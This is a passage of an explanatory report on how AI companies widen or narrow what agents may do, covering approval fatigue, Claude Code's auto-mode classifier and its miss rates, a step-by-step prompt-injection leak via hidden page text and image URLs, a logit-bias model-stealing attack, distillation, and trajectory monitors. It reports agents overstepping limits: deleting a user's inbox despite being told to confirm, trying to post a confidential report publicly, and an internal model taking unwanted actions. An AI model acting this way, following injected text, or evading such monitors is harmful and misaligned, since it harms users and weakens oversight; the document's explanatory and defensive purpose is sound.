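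OpenAI's stated reason was that ChatGPT could now "move beyond answering questions to getting real work done". Reuters (2026) linked the launch to growing competition over AI tools for professional use. Under the replacement safeguards, users decide what the agent may access and when it must ask, administrators can restrict its tools and network access, and a feature called Auto-review has a model examine important actions before they happen.

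Work's design also limits what the agent can access. Shlok found that its browser runs on a separate service, which holds the user's logins, and that a permissions record lists the sites where the agent may act. Work suggests tasks based on the user's calendar and email but acts on them only after the user accepts. Shlok expects this approval step to disappear and considers the true goal to be an agent that completes the tasks it predicts.

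Most published figures on how long agents work alone are descriptions by the companies that sell them. In 2025, automated tasks in OpenAI's Atlas browser tended to stop after a few minutes, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026). A year later, OpenAI said its agents could work for hours. Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, runs research agents overnight with Anthropic's software and reviews the results in the morning. At its developer conference in September 2026, OpenAI introduced agents that "can take on ongoing responsibilities", according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). The length of a single run matters less for these assignments because they have no obvious end.

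OpenAI is also combining its product for answering questions with its product for taking actions, so people who want only answers will get them from a product that can also act. In early November it planned to merge the Chat and Work tabs (Mangalam, 2026, *OpenAI is merging Chat and Work into one ChatGPT experience*). By November 26 the merger was under way, with a shared usage limit that heavy users might reach sooner (Sunil, 2026, *ChatGPT users may hit limits sooner as OpenAI merges Chat and Work*).

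### Why approval of each step weakens

Claude Code, a coding agent that Anthropic released in February 2025, originally asked the user for approval before every file change and every command. This let the user check each step, but work stopped whenever the user was away. If an overnight job needs 200 approvals and its owner checks her phone every ten minutes, each request waits five minutes on average, and the approvals add almost 17 hours.

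People who stay at their desks to approve an agent's actions soon stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and reports that users accepted 93% of prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A careful reviewer would also approve most commands, because most are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users also took steps to avoid the prompts. In June 2026 about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written rules to approve some commands in advance, and most of these rules allowed nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

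To test attention more directly, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research company, to do coding work without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

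Such a weak check is worth much less to a business. In the earlier example, where the reviewer caught 80% of errors, a $10 check was worthwhile if an uncaught error cost more than $1,250. If the reviewer catches only 13.6%, the threshold rises to about $7,350. The testers may have cared less than a company's own staff would, since the code was not theirs and they had nothing at stake. Even so, the decline during a session is hard to explain except by fatigue.

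An agent told to ask before acting may still act without asking unless the system enforces the instruction. In a February 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), a user of OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, described telling it to "confirm before acting" and then watching it delete her inbox. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

### Automatic approval

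Anthropic's answer was auto mode, which lets a model approve or block actions in the user's place. It appeared as a preview on March 24, 2026, and became available to all Claude Code users on July 10, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic said it introduced the mode because with constant prompts "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". On August 14 it became the default for new sessions on several paid plans, and in October Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps.

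Anthropic describes how an action gets through:

1. Reading or searching files needs no approval, and neither does editing files inside the project, because the user can undo those edits.
2. For anything riskier, such as a command or a web request, a model called a classifier answers yes or no in a single token. Anthropic tuned it to block when in doubt.
3. If the first answer is to block, the classifier considers the action again, this time reasoning at length.
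4. If it still blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it has to go back to the user.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved. The first check outputs only one bit per action, and Anthropic uses it to give another model a much wider output channel.

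The second check greatly reduces interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the share wrongly blocked would have been 8.5% with the first check alone, compared with 0.4% with both. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the share that got past the classifier rose from 6.6% with the first check alone to 17% with both. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both checks could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user.

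Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, far more than the paid testers did. The testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so using both would have blocked 943. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

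The comparison also depends on how carefully people were checking before and how many commands agents run afterward. Anthropic conceded in its engineering account that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action closely, and it still recommends human review for important changes to live systems. The testers missed 910 dangerous commands and auto mode missed 116, about an eighth as many. If a company responds to auto mode by letting its agents run eight times as many commands, roughly as many dangerous ones will get through as before.

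There are signs of that response. Teams that adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes, and one engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four sessions at once. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) also reports that people increasingly run several tasks in parallel. A 25% increase is far less than an eightfold one, but the figure measures finished changes, and agents may run many more commands for each change.

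Auto mode did well in outside tests that Anthropic arranged. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote attacks on it, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each, and none succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without permission checks, so the low success rate is mostly due to the models themselves. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time when the model had full access and 5.8% of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which suggests that a second check helps more when the model is easier to fool.

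People still supervise agents, but at different points in the work. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. The engineer with several sessions open still reads each review that Claude writes of a colleague's code before it goes out. Demirer and colleagues' model of work predicts that a firm will drop the checks between steps and keep the one at the end. This works if people can see what went wrong from the plan or the finished result. But rejecting the result doesn't help if the agent has already sent a confidential report to a public website, as Claude once tried to do inside Anthropic after an upload failed.

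| Restriction | Date set | Date loosened | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's browser cannot submit forms | March 2023 | January 2025, with Operator | Approval before orders and emails; user enters passwords; monitoring by a second model |
| ChatGPT's code has no internet access | March 2023 | Partly by January 2026; fully in ChatGPT Work, July 2026; still in force in Chat in August 2026 | Downloads only from addresses already viewed; network controls for organizations using Work |
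| Plugins act only on a user's explicit request | March 2023 | April 2026, with workspace agents; July 2026, with ChatGPT Work | Standing instructions, permissions set in advance, automatic review of important actions |
| ChatGPT cannot browse, after the paywall complaints | July 2023 | September 2023 | Browsing for paying customers, with links to sources |
| Claude Code asks before each file change and command | February 2025 | March 2026 as an option; August 2026 by default | Classifier that blocks risky actions and returns to the user after repeated blocks |
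| Codex has no internet access | May 2025 | June 2025 | Access off by default; lists of approved sites and request types |
| GitHub's Copilot coding agent works behind a fixed firewall | 2025 | July 2025 | Firewall on by default; customers can edit it or turn it off |

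## What revenue and usage show

By the end of July 2026, Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $65 billion and OpenAI's was over $40 billion, according to *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. Both companies grew while letting their models do more with less supervision. That fits the economic case for wide channels, but revenue would also have risen if customers were paying only for more capable models. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public.

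### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26. Lorica (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO* that the company took in $41 million in 2023 and $4.6 billion two years later. The first six months of 2026 alone brought in $16.3 billion. A week after the filing, Anthropic amended it to add third-quarter revenue of $17 billion.

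The notes to the accounts divide revenue by how customers pay. 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, a Chinese analysis of the filing, gives these figures:

| | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers charged for what they use | $3.80 billion (83%) | $13.06 billion (80%) |
| Subscriptions | $0.79 billion (17%) | $3.22 billion (20%) |

The 80% is not agents' share of revenue. A company that pays by the token may be running a coding agent or a chatbot that only answers customers' questions, and a subscriber may leave Claude Code working overnight or just ask for recipes.

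In the third quarter of 2026, people on Claude Enterprise, the plan for large organizations, spent less than $75 a month on average if they did not use Claude Code. The top 5% of those who did use it spent about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500 a month.

Comparing the heaviest Claude Code users with the average colleague without it exaggerates the gap, but it does establish a minimum. One Claude Code user in 20 spends 20 times as much as that average colleague, so the average Claude Code user would bring in as much as the colleague even if the other 95% spent nothing.

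The typical gap is probably several-fold. *A coding assistant now bills $13 a day per programmer* (Rojas, 2026) reports that figure for Claude Code at large companies, up from about $6 some months earlier. At $13 a day, 20 days of use a month would cost $260, about three and a half times the $75. Some of the people without Claude Code may also use Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, so the $75 may not be purely a price for chat.

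### How much Claude Code earns

Anthropic said in February 2026 that its run-rate revenue was $14 billion and that Claude Code's had passed $2.5 billion, about 18% of the total. Its revenue from all coding agents was higher, because companies such as Cursor and Cognition build their own agents on Anthropic's models and pay for the tokens.

According to 虎嗅网, press reports that Claude Code passed $14 billion by June rely on an estimate by TickerTrends, a data firm that extrapolated from the February figure. TickerTrends estimated an annual rate of $15.1 billion for August 10. Rojas (2026) reports in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* that one company's coding assistant took most of that market, which would mean more than $17 billion in a year. Claude Code is the most likely candidate, but it could hardly have earned that much if its annual rate was only $15.1 billion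 in August. The two estimates may count different things, but neither is firm enough to show how much of Anthropic's growth came from its coding agent.

TickerTrends' $8.8 billion revenue figure for OpenAI's Codex is even weaker evidence. The firm estimated OpenAI's revenue from businesses and assumed that 45% of it came from Codex, so the figure cannot show whether Codex is the reason businesses pay OpenAI.

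### OpenAI's revenue from businesses

OpenAI has not published accounts like Anthropic's, but its president, Greg Brockman, said at a conference on November 4 that annualized revenue rose 70% in the third quarter and the enterprise business doubled. *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports his remarks and cites a Reuters report that enterprise customers now bring in most of OpenAI's revenue.

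These figures imply that OpenAI's non-enterprise revenue, much of which comes from individual ChatGPT users, grew by at most 48% over the quarter. Suppose total revenue rose from 100 to 170. If enterprise customers supplied at least half of the 170, revenue from them rose from at least 42.5 to at least 85. Other revenue then started at no more than 57.5 and ended at no more than 85.

Enterprise growth is only a rough measure of demand for agents, because businesses also buy ordinary chat accounts. But OpenAI's managers name Codex as an important reason for the recent acceleration.

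Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI in revenue with a far smaller audience. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and OpenAI $6.7 billion, according to figures the Wall Street Journal obtained. Anthropic's figure includes some revenue from sales through cloud providers that OpenAI would leave out, but Anthropic was probably ahead on any reasonable measure. About 48% of its revenue in the first half of the year came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Removing that entire share would cut its second-quarter revenue to about $6 billion, slightly below OpenAI's, but this would be an extreme correction because the cloud providers keep only part of what customers pay.

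### How many people use agents

OpenAI's agents grew very quickly in 2026, though from a small base.

| Date in 2026 | Weekly users | What OpenAI counted |
|---|---|---|
| February | Under 1 million | Codex |
| June 2 | Over 5 million | Codex |
| July 21 | About 10 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| August | About 20 million | Coding and work agents |

Part of the growth after June comes from counting more products. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, it also moved Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app, where many more people would come across it. These changes don't explain the earlier growth from under 1 million to 5 million.

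Programmers were still the largest group of Codex users in June, but about 20% of users did other knowledge work, and OpenAI said this group was growing more than three times as fast. They mostly used Codex to make reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts. Somebody reads a contract before it takes effect, so for some of this work an agent must be able to gather material and edit files but doesn't need permission to act on the outside world.

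OpenAI's own staff have adopted agents most widely. In *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, Constantin (2026) describes a company paper reporting that the share rose from about 40% to 98% and that use by non-developers grew 137-fold. Constantin points out that OpenAI both sells the product and measured its success. Its employees also know the product unusually well and probably don't pay for it, so their usage is a poor guide to what customers would buy.

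ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, so the 20 million people using agents in August were about one in sixty. Dividing OpenAI's $40 billion run-rate by 1.2 billion users gives $33 per user a year, or about $2.80 a month. If half of the revenue came from businesses, the other half would be about $1.40 per user a month.

| Group | Revenue per user per month |
|---|---|
| All ChatGPT users, counting all of OpenAI's revenue | About $2.80 |
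| Claude Enterprise users without Claude Code | Under $75 |
| Programmers using Claude Code 20 days a month at a large company | About $260 |
| Top 5% of Claude Code users on Claude Enterprise | Up to $1,500 |

The largest jump in the table, between ChatGPT's users and office workers on Claude Enterprise, has little to do with output channels, because most people use ChatGPT free while employers pay for every Claude Enterprise user. The gap between employees with and without Claude Code is better evidence of what channels are worth, although programmers might spend more than their colleagues on any AI product.

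Low revenue per person can still add up to a large business. Half of $40 billion is $20 billion a year, mostly from a product that people use by typing a message and reading the reply. Some subscribers pay partly for the agents in their plans, so not all of that revenue comes from answers.

### What people ask ChatGPT for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a working paper by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, provides the best evidence on how people use a chatbot. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts between May 2024 and the middle of 2025, and had a language model sort the messages into three categories so that no person read them. "Asking" meant seeking information or advice, "doing" meant requesting a piece of work such as an email or a program, and "expressing" covered messages in which the user did neither.

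Asking made up 49% of messages, doing 40% and expressing 11%. People were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so nearly 9 billion of them were asking. Asking was growing faster than doing, and users seemed more satisfied with the replies to asking messages.

The order was reversed at work, where doing made up 56% of messages, and about three quarters of those involved writing. This matters for revenue because employers pay much more per user than consumers do. The study excluded business accounts, where the share of doing may be even higher.

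"Doing" in this study includes writing text for the user to act on. When ChatGPT drafted an email in 2024, the user still had to read, copy and send it. Nearly everything in the sample reached a person as text, because the data end at about the time OpenAI released ChatGPT agent. The results therefore suggest that an oracle able to write freely could have handled most of what ChatGPT's users wanted.

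However, people could request only what the product could do. That hardly anyone asked ChatGPT to book a campsite before 2025 is weak evidence of whether they wanted it to. The quick growth of Codex and ChatGPT Work since then suggests that some people did want it to act for them, at least for work on a computer.

### Wide channels that sold badly

Some products that let ChatGPT do more found few users. OpenAI closed its original plugins in the spring of 2024, a year after introducing them, and directed people to customized versions of ChatGPT. Sam Altman had told developers in May 2023 that plugins other than browsing had not found a market, according to notes by Raza Habib, who ran the software company Humanloop. Altman thought many companies would rather have ChatGPT in their apps than their apps in ChatGPT. OpenAI gave them a way to do this in June 2023, when it released function calling.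 The plugins in ChatGPT's current directory are a later product with the same name.

OpenAI began phasing out Atlas, its web browser with ChatGPT built in, on July 9, 2026 (董, *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*), less than a year after releasing it. OpenAI put a browser in the ChatGPT desktop app instead, so users kept an agent that could browse. The closure is better evidence that people dislike changing browsers than that they dislike agents.

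Checkout inside ChatGPT is stronger evidence against the idea that wider output channels always sell better. OpenAI introduced it in September 2025 to let shoppers buy products without leaving the conversation. In March 2026, it said the first version had not been flexible enough and that merchants would use their own checkouts while it focused on helping people find products. A Walmart executive told Wired that month that the conversion rate was three times lower for products sold inside the chat than for those that required clicking through to Walmart's site.

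For example, if 30 of every 1,000 shoppers bought after clicking a link, only 10 would have bought inside the chat. A store that earns $5 on each sale would make $150 from the link and $50 from the wider channel, the chat checkout. The two groups contained different products, so the checkout may not explain the whole difference. Buying in the chat saved shoppers one click, but they may well have preferred a site where they could fill a basket, see delivery times and use an account they already had, none of which the chat offered.

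Plugins and checkout connected ChatGPT to services people could already use easily, whereas coding agents took over hours of work. The earlier calculation about human checks predicts this difference, because removing a step is worth little when the step is short and the person doing it adds something useful.

### Why revenue does not isolate the channel

Models improved during the same months that companies widened their channels, and customers pay for better models. According to Lorica, models that Anthropic had released in the six months before September accounted for more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue. Claude Code existed throughout that period, so customers who moved to the latest model often got better work through an unchanged channel.

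The third quarter is also a useful test because growth slowed just as auto mode was spreading through Claude Code. Anthropic's revenue rose about 150% from the first quarter to the second, but only about 45% from the second to the third. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company also returned to an operating loss.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown mainly to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals'. He also mentions problems over data retention and claims that customers use less in the summer. Large percentage increases also get harder to repeat as a company grows, and firms may take months to change how they work after limits loosen. The quarter is hard to explain if channel width was the main driver of sales, though auto mode may still have earned something.

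Agents also bring in more revenue because they use more tokens, regardless of how much the customer benefits. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, and each step adds 1,000 tokens to the text it has to reread. By the end, it has read 5.05 million tokens. At $5 per million tokens, that costs the customer about $25, compared with half a cent for a question with a 1,000-token prompt. Sellers usually discount text the model has just read. If they charge a tenth of the price for that text, the job still costs about $3, or 600 times as much as the question.

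Almost all of that $3 pays for what the agent reads. If each step sends a 20-token command, the agent's total output is 2,000 tokens, no more than a long chat reply. Revenue from agents therefore depends more on how much they read than on how much they are allowed to do.

A customer's bill can also shrink without the product becoming less valuable. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figure of a 40% saving per task compared with its previous Opus model. A customer who paid $10 for a task would now pay $6 for the same result. If the customer ran the same number of tasks, Anthropic's revenue from them would fall by 40%. They would have to run two thirds more tasks to keep it level.

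Prices also reflect competition for market share. By the time OpenAI's agents passed 7 million weekly users in July, the company had already suspended its limit on how much subscribers could use them in a five-hour period. Within hours, Anthropic extended a promotional price and raised Claude Code's weekly limit by 50%, according to 董. Subscribers who join for unlimited use at a fixed fee might leave if the fee rose enough to cover the cost of their use. Anthropic also counts computing for free users as a sales and marketing expense, which suggests that it regards free chat as a way to find customers for something else.

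Finally, programming suits agents better than most other work. Programmers can test whether code works, so a company can leave an agent alone and still catch many of its mistakes. Lorica adds that cheaper software leads companies to build more of it, while an insurer that processes claims faster still has the same number of claims. An agent for insurers might save as much time on each job but have far lower sales.

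Cowork will be a better guide to demand outside programming. Rijo reports that, according to Anthropic, Cowork's adoption outpaced Claude Code's at the same point after release. But Cowork appeared a year later, when Anthropic had better models and many more customers. Anthropic began merging Cowork with its chat app in September 2026, and OpenAI is making a similar change, so it will be harder to tell which subscribers pay for answers and which pay for actions.

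### Comparisons that hold the model fixed

In a fair test, a seller would offer similar customers the same model at the same time, in versions that differ only in what the model may do. One version might answer from the customer's text alone, another could also search the web and run code in a sandbox, a third could act after a person approved, and a fourth could act without approval. The seller would assign customers to versions at random, vary the price and count how many stayed. An AI company could run this test fairly easily, but it would have commercial reasons to keep the results private.

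Public prices help only a little in estimating the value of letting a model act. Developers pay the same rate for a model's output tokens whether a person reads them or a program executes them, so the seller earns more from letting the model act only if customers use more tokens. Some tools have a separate price. For example, Anthropic introduced web search for developers in 2025 at $10 per thousand searches, plus the tokens needed to read the results.

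Benchmarks come closer to a controlled comparison, because developers often test the same model with and without tools. In November 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published such comparisons for its model Kimi K2 Thinking. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions from many academic fields, the model scored 23.9% without tools and 44.9% with them. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students, running code raised its score from 94.5% to 99.1%.

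The value of the tools depended on how much the model could already do without them. They added 21 correct answers per 100 questions on the harder test, but fewer than five on the mathematics competition. If each hard question took ten searches at one cent each, the searches would cost $10 per 100 questions, or about 48 cents for each extra correct answer, excluding token costs. A customer who valued a correct answer at $20 would be willing to pay that.

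These tests support Gwern's claim about better answers. They do not measure the value of letting a model send an email or move money, because the model's final product in every test was an answer.

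## Where companies and customers pay for narrower channels

Some customers would pay for a model that can't send email. A law firm whose model reads clients' files may have more to lose from one leaked file than it could gain from automatic replies. AI companies also restrict what their models reveal so that rivals can't copy them. Shops try to keep other companies' agents out, and developers have held back their own models after a scare.

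### Customers with secrets

Prompt injection can leak confidential material when a model has access to that material, reads text written by an outsider, and can send data out. Suppose a buyer at a furniture company asks a model to check a supplier's web page against the company's private price limits.

1. The model opens the page, which contains hidden text telling it to look up the most the company will pay.
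2. It finds the figure in the company's files.
3. Following the hidden text, it requests a web address that ends with the figure.
4. The supplier reads the figure in its server's records.

A price of up to $10 million, specified to the dollar, takes 24 bits, which fit in four characters of a web address, so a cap on the length of the model's replies would not prevent the leak. The buyer might not notice it, because the address could belong to an image in the reply, and displaying the image would send a request to that address.

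Removing any one of the three ingredients prevents the leak. The buyer needs the model to read both the page and the price limits, so sending is the easiest to give up. On February 13, OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts sending. The table lists OpenAI's restrictions alongside the route each one likely closes.

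| Feature | In Lockdown Mode | How it could carry data out |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only | Data in the address of a live page |
| Images from the web | Not retrieved | Data in the address of the image |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off | Requests to many sites; forms the agent submits |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | No network access | A program can contact any server |
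| File downloads for analysis | Off, but users can upload files themselves | Data in the address of the file |

In Lockdown Mode, no live request leaves OpenAI's network. How much the user loses depends on how quickly the information goes out of date. A stored copy of a statute is probably good enough for a lawyer, but last week's air fares are nearly useless to someone booking a flight.

The model can still read malicious instructions when the setting is on. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page, warns that text hidden in a stored web page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. The furniture buyer's price limit would stay private, but the model might recommend the dishonest supplier. Users can also turn the setting off for a single chat, and the setting doesn't affect network access in Codex.

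OpenAI first offered Lockdown Mode on plans for large organizations, schools and hospitals. In June it extended the setting to small businesses and personal accounts, including the Free plan (Chowdhry, 2026, *OpenAI Introduces Lockdown Mode To Reduce Prompt Injection Data Exfiltration Risks*). The main drawback for users is therefore lost features rather than a higher price. OpenAI has not said how many people use Lockdown Mode, but it designed the setting for "a small set of highly security-conscious users" and told most people they did not need it.

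That advice fits the buyer's condition for choosing a wide channel. If live browsing and agent mode are worth $30 a month to someone, and the chance of a leak is one in 10,000 each month, Lockdown Mode makes sense only if a leak would cost more than $300,000. An executive planning a merger could easily lose that much, but most people planning a holiday could not.

Large organizations can also choose which connected apps their staff may use in Lockdown Mode, and for which actions. OpenAI advises against enabling any action in an app the organization doesn't trust, even reading, presumably because the app's operator can see what the model searches for. It also advises against writing through a trusted app if an outsider might see the result, such as a comment on a public page. Reading from trusted apps is safer, as is writing where only colleagues can see. An administrator puts employees in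 a Lockdown role, which overrides permissions they hold through other roles. The main burden is probably the time it takes to work out who can see the result of every action in every app.

Like OpenAI with Codex, Anthropic limits the data its agents can send out and keeps passwords and keys where the agents can't read them, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026).

These walls also make it easier to give a model more freedom inside them. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. Better safeguards and training have made failures less likely, but the damage a failure could do grows with the model's access. Anthropic thinks companies now give up so much by not deploying agents that adoption makes sense if they can make the products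 safe. A customer who pays for a sandbox may therefore be buying a wider channel overall.

Intelligence agencies have bought stricter isolation. In May 2024 Microsoft told Bloomberg that it had installed GPT-4 for the US government on a network with no internet connection. The model could read files and answer questions but could not learn from the files or the web. An agency can isolate a whole network and let the model work fairly freely within it, although Lampson had dismissed total isolation as impractical for a single program.

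About 10,000 people could in theory have used Microsoft's system. Prices for classified systems are rarely public, but isolating a system for so few users makes it expensive per user. If a separate system cost $20 million a year to run, it would need $2,000 a year from each of 10,000 users to break even, about 60 times OpenAI's average revenue per ChatGPT user. Agencies may well pay that much, since they can't legally put secret files into an ordinary chatbot.

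### Keeping rivals from copying a model

AI companies' products reveal some of their makers' secrets with every reply. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and showed users only a summary of that reasoning. Its launch article, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, gave "competitive advantage" as one reason, along with user experience and the wish to monitor honest reasoning. OpenAI thought it might lose that honesty if it trained the model to produce reasoning fit for customers to read.

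A rival could use the full reasoning for distillation, training one model on another's output. A model learns much more from a worked solution than from the answer alone. Hiding the reasoning also costs OpenAI little revenue, because it charges for the hidden tokens. If a model reasons for 2,000 tokens and replies in 300, the customer pays for 2,300 and sees 13% of them. Customers also lose a way to check the work. A bank that wants to know why a model flagged a payment can read only the summary.

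OpenAI and Google narrowed another channel in 2024 after Carlini and colleagues, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that customers could reconstruct part of a model from the probabilities it reported. A language model's last step computes a score for every token in its vocabulary:

z = Wx

Here x is a list of h numbers that the model computes from the prompt, and W is a fixed table of weights with one row for each token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and h equal to 2,048, z has 50,000 entries, all determined by the 2,048 numbers in x. Someone who collects more than 2,048 lists of scores will find that the extra ones are weighted sums of the others. Counting the independent lists gives h, a design detail that companies often keep secret. The lists also reveal W, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

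OpenAI's API reported probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a bonus to any token's score. An attacker could give the same large bonus to four tokens and a fifth reference token, making those five the most likely. The logarithm of a token's probability is its score minus a constant shared by all tokens. Subtracting the reference token's log probability from each of the other four removes both the constant and the bonus, leaving the differences between the original scores. At four tokens per request, covering every token takes about 12,500 requests.

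Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole last layer of two of OpenAI's older models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder. The changes affected few honest customers because the attack relied on two features that those customers rarely needed to use together.

Distillation from ordinary replies is harder to prevent, because someone copying a model wants the same text as other customers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach without attracting notice. Anthropic responded with detectors for suspicious patterns and stricter checks on some accounts. If each reply ran to 500 tokens and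 cost $15 per million tokens, 16 million replies would have brought in $120,000. Anthropic loses very little revenue by turning such customers away, compared with the cost of training a model.

A thief who copied the weights would not need any of the model's replies. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard, ASL-3, which includes egress bandwidth controls that limit how fast data can leave the systems holding the weights. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that these controls make a model's size an advantage to the defender, because a thief has to send so much data that the traffic looks unusual and security systems can block it. Copying a terabyte takes two and a quarter hours at a gigabit per second, but 93 days at a megabit per second.

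Text takes up so little data that a limit of this kind doesn't have to inconvenience customers. The 100 billion words a day that OpenAI's models wrote in early 2024 would fit through a connection of roughly 50 megabits per second, about what a household uses. Anthropic expects eventually to set limits so low that even a thief who had otherwise broken into its systems would have great difficulty stealing a model's weights before being noticed. Setting the limits also forced Anthropic to learn where its data was going, which helped it detect other attacks. The company reserved the right to turn off such measures for a model that turned out not to need them.

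### Shops and websites that want agents out

A website owner may gain nothing from an agent's visit. A shop sells advertising and extra products to people who look around, while an agent can find one item and leave. A publisher loses a reader if a model repeats its article, which is why OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's browsing feature in July 2023.

Website owners can block these visits or charge for them. In July 2025 Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and testing a way for sites to charge crawlers per page. At one cent a page, a research agent that reads 100 pages would owe a dollar. Its user might pay that for an investment report but not for a recipe.

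A site can do this only if it can tell an agent from a person. Identifying agents was part of Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for the user. *Tool or Intruder* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) reports that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products could not use the Amazon Store. Amazon could have blocked the assistant if it had identified itself in the line of text that a browser sends to each site, but Perplexity declined to have it do so. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorized access to computers, and a similar California law.

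In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep its Comet assistant out of password-protected parts of Amazon's site while the case continued. The judge found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, first suspended the temporary order and then threw it out on August 4. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how this law applies to agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The court concluded that Amazon would probably fail to prove its claim, because the user is the one who accesses Amazon, with help from Perplexity's tool. Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns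 Amazon injunction* reports that the court also thought the order would hold back a new technology, and that it limited its ruling to the facts before it. The decision left the lawsuit itself undecided.

Those facts include how Comet works. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots on the user's own computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. ChatGPT Work's browser instead runs on a separate online service that holds the user's logins. A court might decide that the company running such a browser is the one gaining access, so the ruling may protect some agents better than others.

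Amazon can still try to detect and block agents by technical means, but the ruling makes it harder for a shop to use this law to narrow a channel that its customers want open. Shoppers get convenience while Amazon may lose advertising revenue, so neither shoppers nor Perplexity have much reason to respect Amazon's wishes.

### Restrictions after danger or an incident

AI companies sometimes also give up sales to limit harm to others. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to put a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale because it was skilled at hacking. Only selected organizations could receive the model's output, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software first.

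On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, so customers got the stronger model for most work while the more dangerous uses stayed restricted. The general restriction had lasted about two months. Anthropic had always meant it to give defenders time, so lifting it fit the plan, but two months is not long for thousands of companies to repair their software.

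OpenAI's restrictions that summer first applied to its own staff. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that took unwanted actions which earlier tests had not predicted. OpenAI withdrew the model, then restored limited access with a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. Checking single actions was no longer enough, because a series of acceptable steps could lead to a result nobody would have approved. Low-bandwidth oracles have the same weakness when people approve their answers one at a time. OpenAI made the first version of the monitor cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less often.

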